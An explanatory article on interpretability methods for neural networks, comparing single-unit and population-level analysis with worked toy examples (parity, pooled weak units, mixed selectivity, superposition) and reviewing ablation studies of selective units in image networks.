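# Testing whether the joint activity of many units reveals properties of a neural network that single-unit analysis misses

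## What does it mean to analyse a population of units instead of single units?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number is the activity of one unit, such as a neuron in a language model or a channel in a network that classifies images. Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, and nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to. To learn how a trained network represents its inputs, researchers can study the units one at a time, or they can treat the activity of many units as one pattern and study what information it carries. Neuroscientists faced the same choice with recordings from brains, and many of the methods come from neuroscience.

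### A layer with three units

Suppose a layer has three units, and a researcher shows the network four photographs: a cat and a dog, each in dim and in bright light.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dim | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat, bright | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog, dim | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dog, bright | 3 | 5 | 4 |

This table is an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Single-unit analysis examines one column at a time. Each row is an activation vector, such as (3, 1, 2) for the dim cat. The vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, which neuroscientists call the state space. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, build the same kind of space from brain recordings, using firing rates averaged over repeated trials. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units.

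A unit's selectivity for a variable is how much its activity differs between the variable's values. Unit 1 averages 4 for cats and 2 for dogs, and unit 2 averages 2 for cats and 4 for dogs. Unit 3 averages 3 for both animals, so it has no selectivity for the animal, although its activity rises from 2 in dim light to 4 in bright light. Neither unit 1 nor unit 2 is enough on its own to identify the animal in every photograph. Unit 1, for example, has the value 3 for both the dim cat and the bright dog, so any cut-off on its activity misclassifies at least one photograph.

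A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. The weights (1, −1, 0) subtract unit 2 from unit 1, giving 2 for both cats and −2 for both dogs. The weights (1, 1, 1) track the light, giving 6 for the dim photographs and 12 for the bright ones. Every row is a combination of these two directions. For example, the dim cat is the first plus twice the second, and the bright dog is four times the second minus the first. All the combinations of a few directions form a subspace, which here is a plane in three-dimensional space. The activity of the three units therefore spans only two dimensions, which cannot be seen from any single column.

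### Reading and intervening

Researchers almost always either read information from activation vectors or intervene on them. To read them, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts a variable from the vectors. A linear probe learns one weight per unit and a cut-off, which amounts to finding a direction. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the linear probe as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for analysing brain scans.

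Researchers usually intervene by ablation, which means removing a unit, a direction or a subspace from the computation, typically by setting it to zero or to its mean, and measuring the effect on the output. To ablate the direction (1, −1, 0) in the small layer, the researcher subtracts from each row the part that lies along that direction. Both dim photographs then become (2, 2, 2) and both bright ones (4, 4, 4), so the layer still encodes brightness but no longer encodes which animal is shown.

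Ablating unit 1 alone, by holding it at its mean of 3, does much less. Unit 2 minus unit 3 is still −1 for both cats and 1 for both dogs. Unit 3 isn't selective for the animal, but it helps because a reader can use it to cancel the effect of the light on unit 2. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) points to evidence that untuned neurons in brains also contribute to the directions along which a population encodes a variable. The network's output can still suffer from the ablation. If the next layer goes on computing unit 1 minus unit 2, it now gets 0 for both the bright cat and the dim dog, so it can no longer tell them apart, even though the information is still in the layer.

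A successful probe and a damaging ablation support different claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a researcher can decode and information that later computation uses, and cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. Ablation results are also ambiguous, because when researchers remove an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words), later components partly make up for the loss. The measured effect therefore mixes what the head did with how the rest of the network responds.

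### The logic of a test

Suppose a linear probe sorts the four photographs into cats and dogs without a mistake. To judge whether this is evidence that the layer represents the animal, a researcher needs a statistic, a number that summarises the result, such as the share of photographs the probe gets right. The null hypothesis is the explanation the researcher is trying to rule out, in this case that the labels have nothing to do with the activity. A control condition shows what the statistic looks like when the null hypothesis is true. The researcher can create one by repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the probe. The p value is the share of control results at least as extreme as the real one.

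There are six ways to label two of the four photographs "cat" and the other two "dog", and a linear probe can fit four of those six labellings perfectly. A random labelling would therefore get a perfect score with probability 4/6, so the p value is about 0.67 and the perfect score is little evidence that the units distinguish cats from dogs. More inputs would help, and so would scoring the probe on inputs it did not see in training.

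*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) applies this logic unit by unit to a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back as input. It measures the mutual information between each unit's activity and a task variable, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It compares the result with those from 10,000 copies of the activity shuffled in time. These copies are a simple kind of surrogate data, artificial activity that keeps some features of the real activity and is otherwise random. Because the study tests many units, it uses Holm's correction to limit the chance of any false positives across all units to 1%. Without a correction, testing 1,000 uninformative units at a 1% threshold would wrongly identify about ten as selective.

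A small p value is evidence only against the null hypothesis that the control implements. Shuffling the labels tests whether activity and label are related, so a small p value from this control does not show that the units had to be analysed together to find the relation.

### When a single unit is a meaningful thing

Comparing units with directions assumes that the units are special in some way, and whether they are depends on the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the network singles them out and so makes features more likely to line up with them. The usual cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the axes are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has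 two positive coordinates, and a ReLU applied along the new axes would leave it unchanged. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes.

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), Whittington and Dorrell give a second reason why a unit might represent a single variable. If activity cannot be negative and large activity is penalised, representing two independent variables with one unit each can minimise the penalty. A privileged basis does not guarantee that each unit represents one variable, though. A network may also represent more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

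Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain both cases. Each transformer layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and so has a privileged basis. The layer adds its results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. Every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix of weights. In principle, one could rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to all those matrices, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour but different coordinates. Unit 512 of the residual stream would therefore have no more meaning than any other direction in it.

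Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, carried out that rotation on a model whose normalisation step they had changed to treat all directions alike. The rotation barely changed the model's performance. But the coordinates were not interchangeable after ordinary training. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values, whereas an arbitrary basis would have spread large features evenly. After ruling out several other causes, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion. In that work, a small language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam showed no privileged basis in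 its residual stream.

Extreme values do not have to mean anything, so they don't show whether residual-stream units carry content that a random direction would not. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models. For each unit in one model, they used part of a set of 627 sentences to find the best-correlated unit in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on the remaining sentences. As a control, they applied a random rotation, which preserves every distance between activation vectors and changes only the axes. If the units were arbitrary, the rotation should not change the correlations.

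Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, and the original units did better in all twelve pairs of models (p = 0.0005). If rotation made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour the original or the rotated units, and all twelve would agree in 2 of 4,096 possible outcomes. The pairs are not fully independent, though, because they all share one model. The low p value reflects how consistent the gap is, but the gap is small. A rotation chosen to maximise the match scored far higher than the original units, which is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

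*Contravariance Theory* (2026) places the privileged axes in the MLP and attention parts of a transformer, not in its residual stream. Training favours the stream's axes only slightly, possibly because MLP neurons write to it, but nobody has tested that explanation yet. In practice, a single-unit analysis examines axes that the architecture defines when it is applied to MLP neurons, but not when it is applied to the residual stream.

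### From the neuron doctrine to the population doctrine

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists could usually record only one neuron at a time, and their major successes were descriptions of single neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place, and searching for each neuron's preferred stimulus became the standard method. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describe the "neuron doctrine" behind this method, which holds that single neurons are the functional as well as the structural units of the nervous system.

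The single-neuron doctrine was harder to apply outside sensory areas. In the motor cortex, neurons' activity correlated with both the path of a movement and the force of the muscles, and these correlations changed over time. In the frontal lobes, many neurons responded to combinations of task variables, a property known as mixed selectivity. Meanwhile, new probes let researchers record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

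Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, gave the resulting change of outlook its name, and Ebitz and Hayden set out its concepts two years later. The population doctrine is the belief that the population, and not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. The idea is older than the label. Donald Hebb wrote about assemblies of cells in 1949, and in the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues were already combining many neurons into "population vectors". Ebitz and Hayden do not want to throw the single neuron out either, and there is a good case for keeping it. Whittington and Dorrell point to grid cells and place cells, two kinds of neuron involved in navigation. They look very similar in a low-dimensional summary of population activity and plainly different one cell at a time. (They concede that the example is a little unfair, since other population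 analyses would separate the two.)

Artificial networks remove the practical obstacle that shaped this history. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) stresses that a researcher can observe every unit at once, under any condition, and alter any unit or connection. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) adds that researchers also know all the weights and the whole training history. Apart from deliberate randomness and tiny rounding differences, the same input gives the same activation vector every time, whereas a biological neuron's response varies from trial to trial.

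With every unit recorded, researchers can't attribute a puzzling result to neurons the electrode didn't reach. The data are still incomplete, because the activation matrix has a column for every unit but rows only for the inputs the researcher chose. "Noise" also has a different meaning here. In the small layer, the light blurs unit 1's response, and because the light is a property of the input, repeating the measurement would not average its effect away.

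### Three meanings of "miss"

The statement that single-unit analysis misses something can make three quite different claims.

Analysing a population of units can reveal a property that no single unit carries. Suppose two units are each either on or off. For one class of input, they are both on or both off, equally often. For the other class, exactly one is on, and each unit is the active one equally often. Each unit is on half the time in either class, so only their joint activity distinguishes the classes. Some properties, such as the number of dimensions that a layer's activity fills, do not exist for a single unit.

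Each unit may also carry the property too weakly for a single-unit analysis to detect. Suppose a hundred units vary independently, and each unit's average activity differs between two equally common classes by a fifth of that unit's standard deviation. The best cut-off on one unit classifies 54% of inputs correctly, barely better than guessing, and a test that corrects for a hundred comparisons may well miss all the units. The best cut-off on their sum classifies 84% correctly. The single units still contain the information, and a single-unit analysis would find it with enough inputs.

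The last possibility is that some units clearly carry the property on their own and the population result only describes it again. Unit 3 separates dim from bright photographs perfectly, so the direction (1, 1, 1) adds nothing about the light beyond what that unit's column already shows. Ebitz and Hayden address the complaint that population analysis is a "trivial repackaging" of familiar facts. They reply that a population description can be worth having even if single neurons fully predict it, since it may be more compact or suggest a new experiment. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't support the claim that single-unit analysis missed anything.

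A high probe score is consistent with all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the population with the best single unit, choosing that unit on one set of inputs and scoring it on another, as de Varda and colleagues did. The comparison may still be unfair. A unit can be examined directly, whereas finding a direction usually requires an extra tool with its own weights, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) points out. A tool with thousands of adjustable weights can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

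## What can a group of units carry that none of its members shows?

Parity, pooling, mixed selectivity and superposition can each let a group of units carry a property that its members don't show individually. In some of these cases, a standard analysis of the whole group misses the property too.

### Parity

The earlier pair of on/off units, whose two classes differ only in whether the units match, is an example of parity. If on is +1 and off is −1, the class is the product of the two values, which is +1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the classes are equally common, each unit alone has zero bits of mutual information with the product, while the two together have one bit.

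A linear probe does no better. It gives each input the score w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + b, where u₁ and u₂ are the units' values. The scores of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b because the weights cancel, and so do the scores of the other two inputs. A perfect probe would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The best linear boundary separates one corner of the square from the other three and classifies three of the four inputs correctly. Least squares and logistic regression don't find even that boundary. The product is uncorrelated with either unit, so on balanced data both methods give weights of zero and the probe performs at chance.

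To find the product, a researcher has to look for an interaction between the units. The correlation between the two units is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a probe given u₁ × u₂ as an extra input succeeds. Searching a real layer takes much more computation, because 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs. If the variable is the product of three units, every pair is uninformative too, and there are about 166 million triples to test.

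The next layer can extract the product with two units. One computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂), the other computes ReLU(−u₁ − u₂), and their sum is 2 when the product is +1 and 0 when it is −1. So a linear probe can sometimes read a variable in one layer that no linear probe could read in the layer before.

Whether the first layer "represents" the product depends partly on how the word is defined. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, point out that the retina already contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but that only a very complex circuit could read it out. They want the information to be explicit, and their test is a linear readout, because a single artificial unit can implement one as a weighted sum and a threshold. The first layer doesn't represent the product by that test.

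### Pooling many weak units

In the second mechanism, every unit carries the variable only weakly. The usual measure of signal strength is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. In a group of 1,000 units, for example, each might have a d′ of 0.1. If activity is normally distributed and the classes are equally common, the best cut-off for telling them apart is halfway between their averages, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For one unit, this is Φ(0.05), or 52%.

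Now average N such units. The distance between the class averages stays the same, while the variance shrinks. If each unit has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ within a class, the sum has N variance terms of σ² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Writing d for the d′ of one unit, the pooled value is therefore

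d′² = Nd² / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With independent units, d′² is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so d′ is about 3.2 and accuracy is about 94%. With a correlation of only 0.01, the denominator becomes 10.99, d′ falls to 0.95 and accuracy falls to 68%. Adding more units hardly helps, because d′² approaches d²/ρ as N grows. That limit is 1 here, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69%.

Neuroscientists found this limit on pooling when they compared neurons with behaviour. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome asked why trained observers are often no more sensitive than one of their own neurons, when pooling should average the noise away. They answered that the neurons share some of their noise. Estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 for this correlation in a motion area of the monkey brain led to the suggestion that accuracy stops improving beyond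 about 100 neurons.

However, the ceiling comes from averaging, which is only one way to read a population. *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) considers a sum with alternating signs, in which shared fluctuations cancel. Its variance is (σ²/N) × (1 − ρ), so positive correlation reduces it. Suppose that 500 of the units are more active for cats and 500 for dogs, still with a d′ of 0.1 each and a correlation of 0.01 between every pair. Subtracting the second group's summed activity from the first's gives an accuracy of 94%, slightly better than with independent units. In the paper's uniform-correlation model, correlation caps accuracy only when all the neurons depend on the variable in the same way.

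Fusi and colleagues define noise as the part of a response that isn't reproducible, and by that definition a deterministic network has none. The formulas still apply if σ describes the spread across different inputs of the same class, such as photographs of cats in different light and poses. Units that respond to the same nuisance variable vary together, which produces the correlation ρ. In the three-unit layer described earlier, brighter light raised all the units at once, so averaging them could not remove the effect of brightness, but subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 did. Both σ and ρ therefore depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. If all the photographs had the same brightness, that source of correlation would disappear.

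Finding a pooled code by testing one unit at a time takes a lot of data. A researcher would need about 3,300 inputs per class to give one unit with a d′ of 0.1 a 50% chance of passing a 5% test corrected for 1,000 comparisons.

### Units that respond to combinations

A unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to more than one variable. The mixing is linear if the unit's response to a combination of variables is a weighted sum of its responses to the separate variables, and nonlinear otherwise. Only nonlinear mixing changes what a linear readout can do.

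Suppose one unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another outputs 1 in bright light and 0 in dim light. A third unit adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only to a cat in bright light.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − 2 × unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, dim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, bright | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
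| Cat, bright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column picks out the dim cat and the bright dog. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two variables, which is the parity problem again. Without unit 3, the four inputs form a square on a plane, and no linear readout can separate those two inputs from the other two. A third unit that mixed the variables linearly would not help, because the points would stay on a plane. The nonlinear unit lifts one corner off the plane, so the points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear readout can then produce all 16 possible labellings of the four inputs instead of 14.

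The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows quickly with the number of conditions. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with k values each. Units that each respond to one variable can span at most 2k − 1 dimensions (counting an overall offset as one), while units that mix the variables nonlinearly can span up to k², one for each combination. With ten values per variable, these limits are 19 and 100 dimensions. The number of labellings that a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with the dimension. The units must also differ from one another, since a thousand copies of unit 3 would add only one dimension.

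The same three researchers and their colleagues had earlier tested the idea on 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order for one of two kinds of memory test, which made 24 conditions. The researchers first removed each neuron's ordinary selectivity for the kind of test by adding noise until its average activity was the same for both. No single neuron then distinguished the two tests on average, but a linear decoder could still tell them apart from the population's activity, and it became more accurate as the trial went on. A linear decoder can't be perfect when the class averages coincide, for the same reason as with parity, but in a space with many dimensions it can get nearly all the conditions right.

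The researchers then counted how many two-way labellings of the conditions a linear decoder could learn. When they enlarged the population with artificial neurons resampled from the real ones, the count approached the maximum of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than 2⁸, or 256. On trials where the monkeys made a mistake, the dimension of the population's activity fell, although a decoder could still identify both objects. The nonlinear part of the responses accounted for the fall. This evidence linking dimension to behaviour is correlational, since the researchers did not manipulate the dimension to see whether mistakes followed.

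Mixing can make it harder for a probe to generalize, as an extreme case shows. If each of the four photographs has its own unit, active for that photograph only, every labelling is linearly readable. But a probe trained to tell cats from dogs on the two dim photographs will put weight only on the units for those photographs. Both units are inactive for the bright photographs, so the probe gives the bright cat and the bright dog the same score and cannot distinguish them.

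*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) quantifies this contrast with two measures. Cross-condition generalisation is a probe's accuracy on combinations absent from its training data. Shattering dimensionality is a linear decoder's accuracy, averaged over all ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. The four dedicated units have the highest possible shattering dimensionality but generalise only at chance level. A plain square gives perfect generalisation for the animal and for the light, but a linear decoder can't read the XOR from it.

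Some arrangements fall in between. In the table, a probe trained on the two bright photographs, with its boundary halfway between them, places the dim cat exactly on that boundary. If unit 3 responded half as strongly, the same probe would classify both dim photographs correctly, and the XOR could still be read by doubling the weight on unit 3. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar arrangement in monkeys that had learned eight combinations of image, action and reward, split between two contexts that switched without warning. In the hippocampus, two prefrontal areas and simulated multi-layer networks, decoders for several variables generalised to new conditions, and many other splits could still be decoded. The usual trade-off between the two measurements is therefore not inevitable.

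How common nonlinear mixing is depends heavily on the system studied and the test used. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports it in 99.9% of 1,000 units in a simulated "reservoir" network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Random weights are therefore enough to produce it, so finding it in a trained network is not by itself evidence of learning. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in real prefrontal and parietal cortex. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* provides a clearer case of its use, in mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one. The XOR of the two cues indicated where the reward was. Some neurons responded to a single type of trial, as unit 3 does, and a fairly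 small number of them represented the reward's location accurately.

These neurons also show that single-unit analysis can detect mixed selectivity. Tabulating a unit's response to every combination of variables reveals the nonlinearity directly, while averaging over all but one variable hides most of it. But no single unit's responses can show how many different labellings the whole set of neurons supports.

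Single neurons can even show whether a code generalises. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons while animals learned an XOR task with two sets of stimuli. Early on, neurons' selectivity for context in one set was not significantly correlated with their selectivity in the other (r = −0.15). By the end of learning, the two were correlated (r = 0.37), and a population decoder trained on one set now worked on the other.

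### More features than units

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. One reads a colour by multiplying each unit's activity by that unit's component of the colour's direction and adding the results.

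| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Scores for red, green, blue | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The score of −0.5 for an absent colour is interference. A ReLU sets this negative score to zero, so the readout recovers each colour exactly when it appears alone. With two colours present, the readout still identifies both, at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and the layer's activity is the same as when no colour is present.

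Researchers often label a unit by the inputs that activate it most. Here that would produce a "red unit" and a "green unit" and miss blue. Unit 2 also has the value 0.87 whether green appears alone or with red. Some population analyses fail as well. The activity has at most two dimensions, so the participation ratio, a soft count of dimensions, can't exceed 2, although the layer carries three features. To find all three directions, a method has to use the fact that few features are active at once, which is the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

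Elhage and colleagues first showed in 2022 that training produces such arrangements. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer units with a matrix W and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Representing another feature reduces one part of the reconstruction error, while interference increases another part. Without the ReLU, the increase is always at least as large as the reduction, so a linear model represents only as many features as it has units. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error whenever only one feature is active.

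The outcome depends on how rare the features are. The model had two units and five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and interfere by +0.31. A ReLU alone does not remove this interference, but a bias of −0.31 cancels it. The bias also reduces the active feature to 0.69, which the network can scale back up.

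Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved conditions under which the readout recovers exactly which features are active, if each feature is either on or off. For d units and n features in a well-spread arrangement, recovery almost always succeeds when the active set is random and the number of active features is small compared with d/log n. To guarantee recovery for every possible set, the number has to stay around √d, so typical inputs can have many more active features than the worst case allows. In one example with 50 features in 25 units, their formula guarantees recovery for any three active features, and they also show a set of six for which it works.

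These results concern how a network stores features, but a network also has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network can compute absolute values on features in superposition, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies more generally how a network can implement logic on such features. The toy results show that superposition is possible and that training can produce it. How much superposition a given language model contains has to be measured, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

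### When a single unit reveals the algorithm

Whittington and Dorrell argue that under the right constraints, single units are very good evidence, even though parity and superposition make them look like poor evidence. They argue that the constraints align each unit's tuning with the algorithm the network uses, and support this with a "twisted" version of XOR from work by Jarvis and colleagues.

Each input has three coordinates. The first two are +1 or −1, and the network has to output their product. The third equals that product multiplied by a small number Δ, so it also encodes the answer, but weakly. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can solve the task in two ways. It can ignore the first two coordinates and amplify the third using two hidden units, one for each answer. Or it can use four hidden units, one for each possible input, and combine their outputs.

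Both solutions give the same outputs, so Whittington and Dorrell compared the sums of their squared weights. The sum is 4/Δ for the two-unit solution, because a fainter signal needs more amplification, and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-unit solution. At Δ = 0.5 the sums are 8 and 5.3, so a network with a penalty on its weights should use four units. At Δ = 1 they are 4 and 4.6, and the two-unit solution has the smaller sum. The sums are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Jarvis and colleagues had found the same switching point by comparing how fast a network learns each solution.

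One hidden unit is enough to tell the solutions apart. If it responds to two of the four inputs, the network is using the third coordinate, and if it responds to only one, the network is treating the task as an XOR. A linear probe for the answer would score 100% on either hidden layer, so it could not distinguish the solutions. Other population measures could, since the hidden activity lies on a line in one solution and forms a tetrahedron in the other. Whittington and Dorrell argue that tuning is useful evidence and there is no reason to discard it, but they don't claim that single units are the only way to find the algorithm.

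The argument depends on conditions that many networks don't meet. Something has to tie the algorithm to the axes of individual units, such as a constraint that activity can't be negative, together with a penalty on activity or weights. Units also specialise in separate variables only when the inputs spread those variables' values widely enough over their possible combinations. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", especially in areas such as vision, where nobody has a precise description of the computation.

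The hidden layer in the twisted XOR also has as many units as either solution needs. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, there are too few units for each feature to have its own, and features share units once they occur rarely enough. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with single units, and a shortage of units makes this less likely, so how much a unit's tuning reveals can differ between networks and between layers of the same network.

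## Do the most selective units in image networks matter most?

Researchers looking for the important units in an image network often start with the selective ones. If a unit is active for photographs of beds and almost nothing else, the network seems likely to use it to recognise bedrooms. Experiments between 2018 and 2024 tested this assumption, mostly on convolutional networks, then the standard architecture for vision. These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of values called a channel or feature map. The experiments treat a whole channel as one unit.

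### Removing units one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience. For each unit, they averaged the activity over the test images of each class. They then compared the highest class average, μ_max, with the mean activity across all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

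The index is 0 if the unit's average activity is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for one class only. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5.

A unit can be more selective by this measure and still carry less information about the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for only one has an index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about the class. A unit that is on for exactly five has an index of only 0.38 but carries 1 bit. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, and the results were similar.

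They studied a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ablated each unit by setting its activity to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. In the MNIST networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the impact of ablating it was 0.095, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means no relationship. Many highly selective units had almost no impact. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective units increased the loss no more than ablating unselective ones.

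Depth may explain part of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it. Selectivity rises from early layers to late ones while the damage falls, so pooling the layers could produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none.

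Setting units to zero also limits how much a very selective unit can matter. A unit with an index of 1 is already at zero for every class but one, so the ablation changes nothing for the other classes. On ImageNet, it can affect at most one image in a thousand, however much the network relies on the unit for that class. (Holding units at their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because the mean is an unusual value for a unit that is usually silent.)

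The study's wider aim was to explain why some networks generalise to new images and others only memorise their training images. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels as more units were ablated. They also lost accuracy faster when random noise was added to all the units at once, which disturbs directions that don't line up with single units. Among 200 networks trained on the same images with true labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

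Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activity, also made networks more robust to ablation. It lowered the units' selectivity and raised their mutual information with the class. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods for understanding networks through such units "may be misleading". But they measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result holds for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, cite a study by Ukita in which the result did not hold for edge orientation, because ablating units strongly selective for orientation impaired classification more than ablating weakly selective ones.

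### Counting the damage class by class

Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so these two losses together lower it by only (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points.

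Many units besides the bed unit mattered to particular classes. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Ablating more selective units tended to cause larger losses in the worst-affected class but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, smaller losses overall. Given only a unit's selectivity for each class, a simple classifier correctly predicted which class ablation would damage most for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on. Guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time.

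However, the largest of 365 accuracy losses will look substantial even if an ablation has no specific effect. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. Suppose an ablation changed the outcome for 5% of the images in every class, and each change was equally likely to be for the better or for the worse. The worst-affected class would lose nearly 5 percentage points by chance. The result therefore needs a control that is also measured by the loss in its worst-affected class.

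Zhou and colleagues compared ablating single units with ablating random directions, each of which contains a little of every unit. To ablate a random direction, they randomly rotated the axes of a layer's activity, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. The rotations alone don't change the network's behavior, because the second undoes the first. In both AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet18, ablating units reduced accuracy in the worst-affected class more than ablating random directions did. Ablating units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified it 1,000 times to plot it.

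This is good evidence that single units in these layers are more specialised than arbitrary directions. However, a rotation tends to even out how much activity lies along each axis, so some of the gap may come from a few very active units. A random rotation is also very unlikely to produce the best direction for bedrooms, so the result doesn't show whether that direction would matter more than the bed unit.

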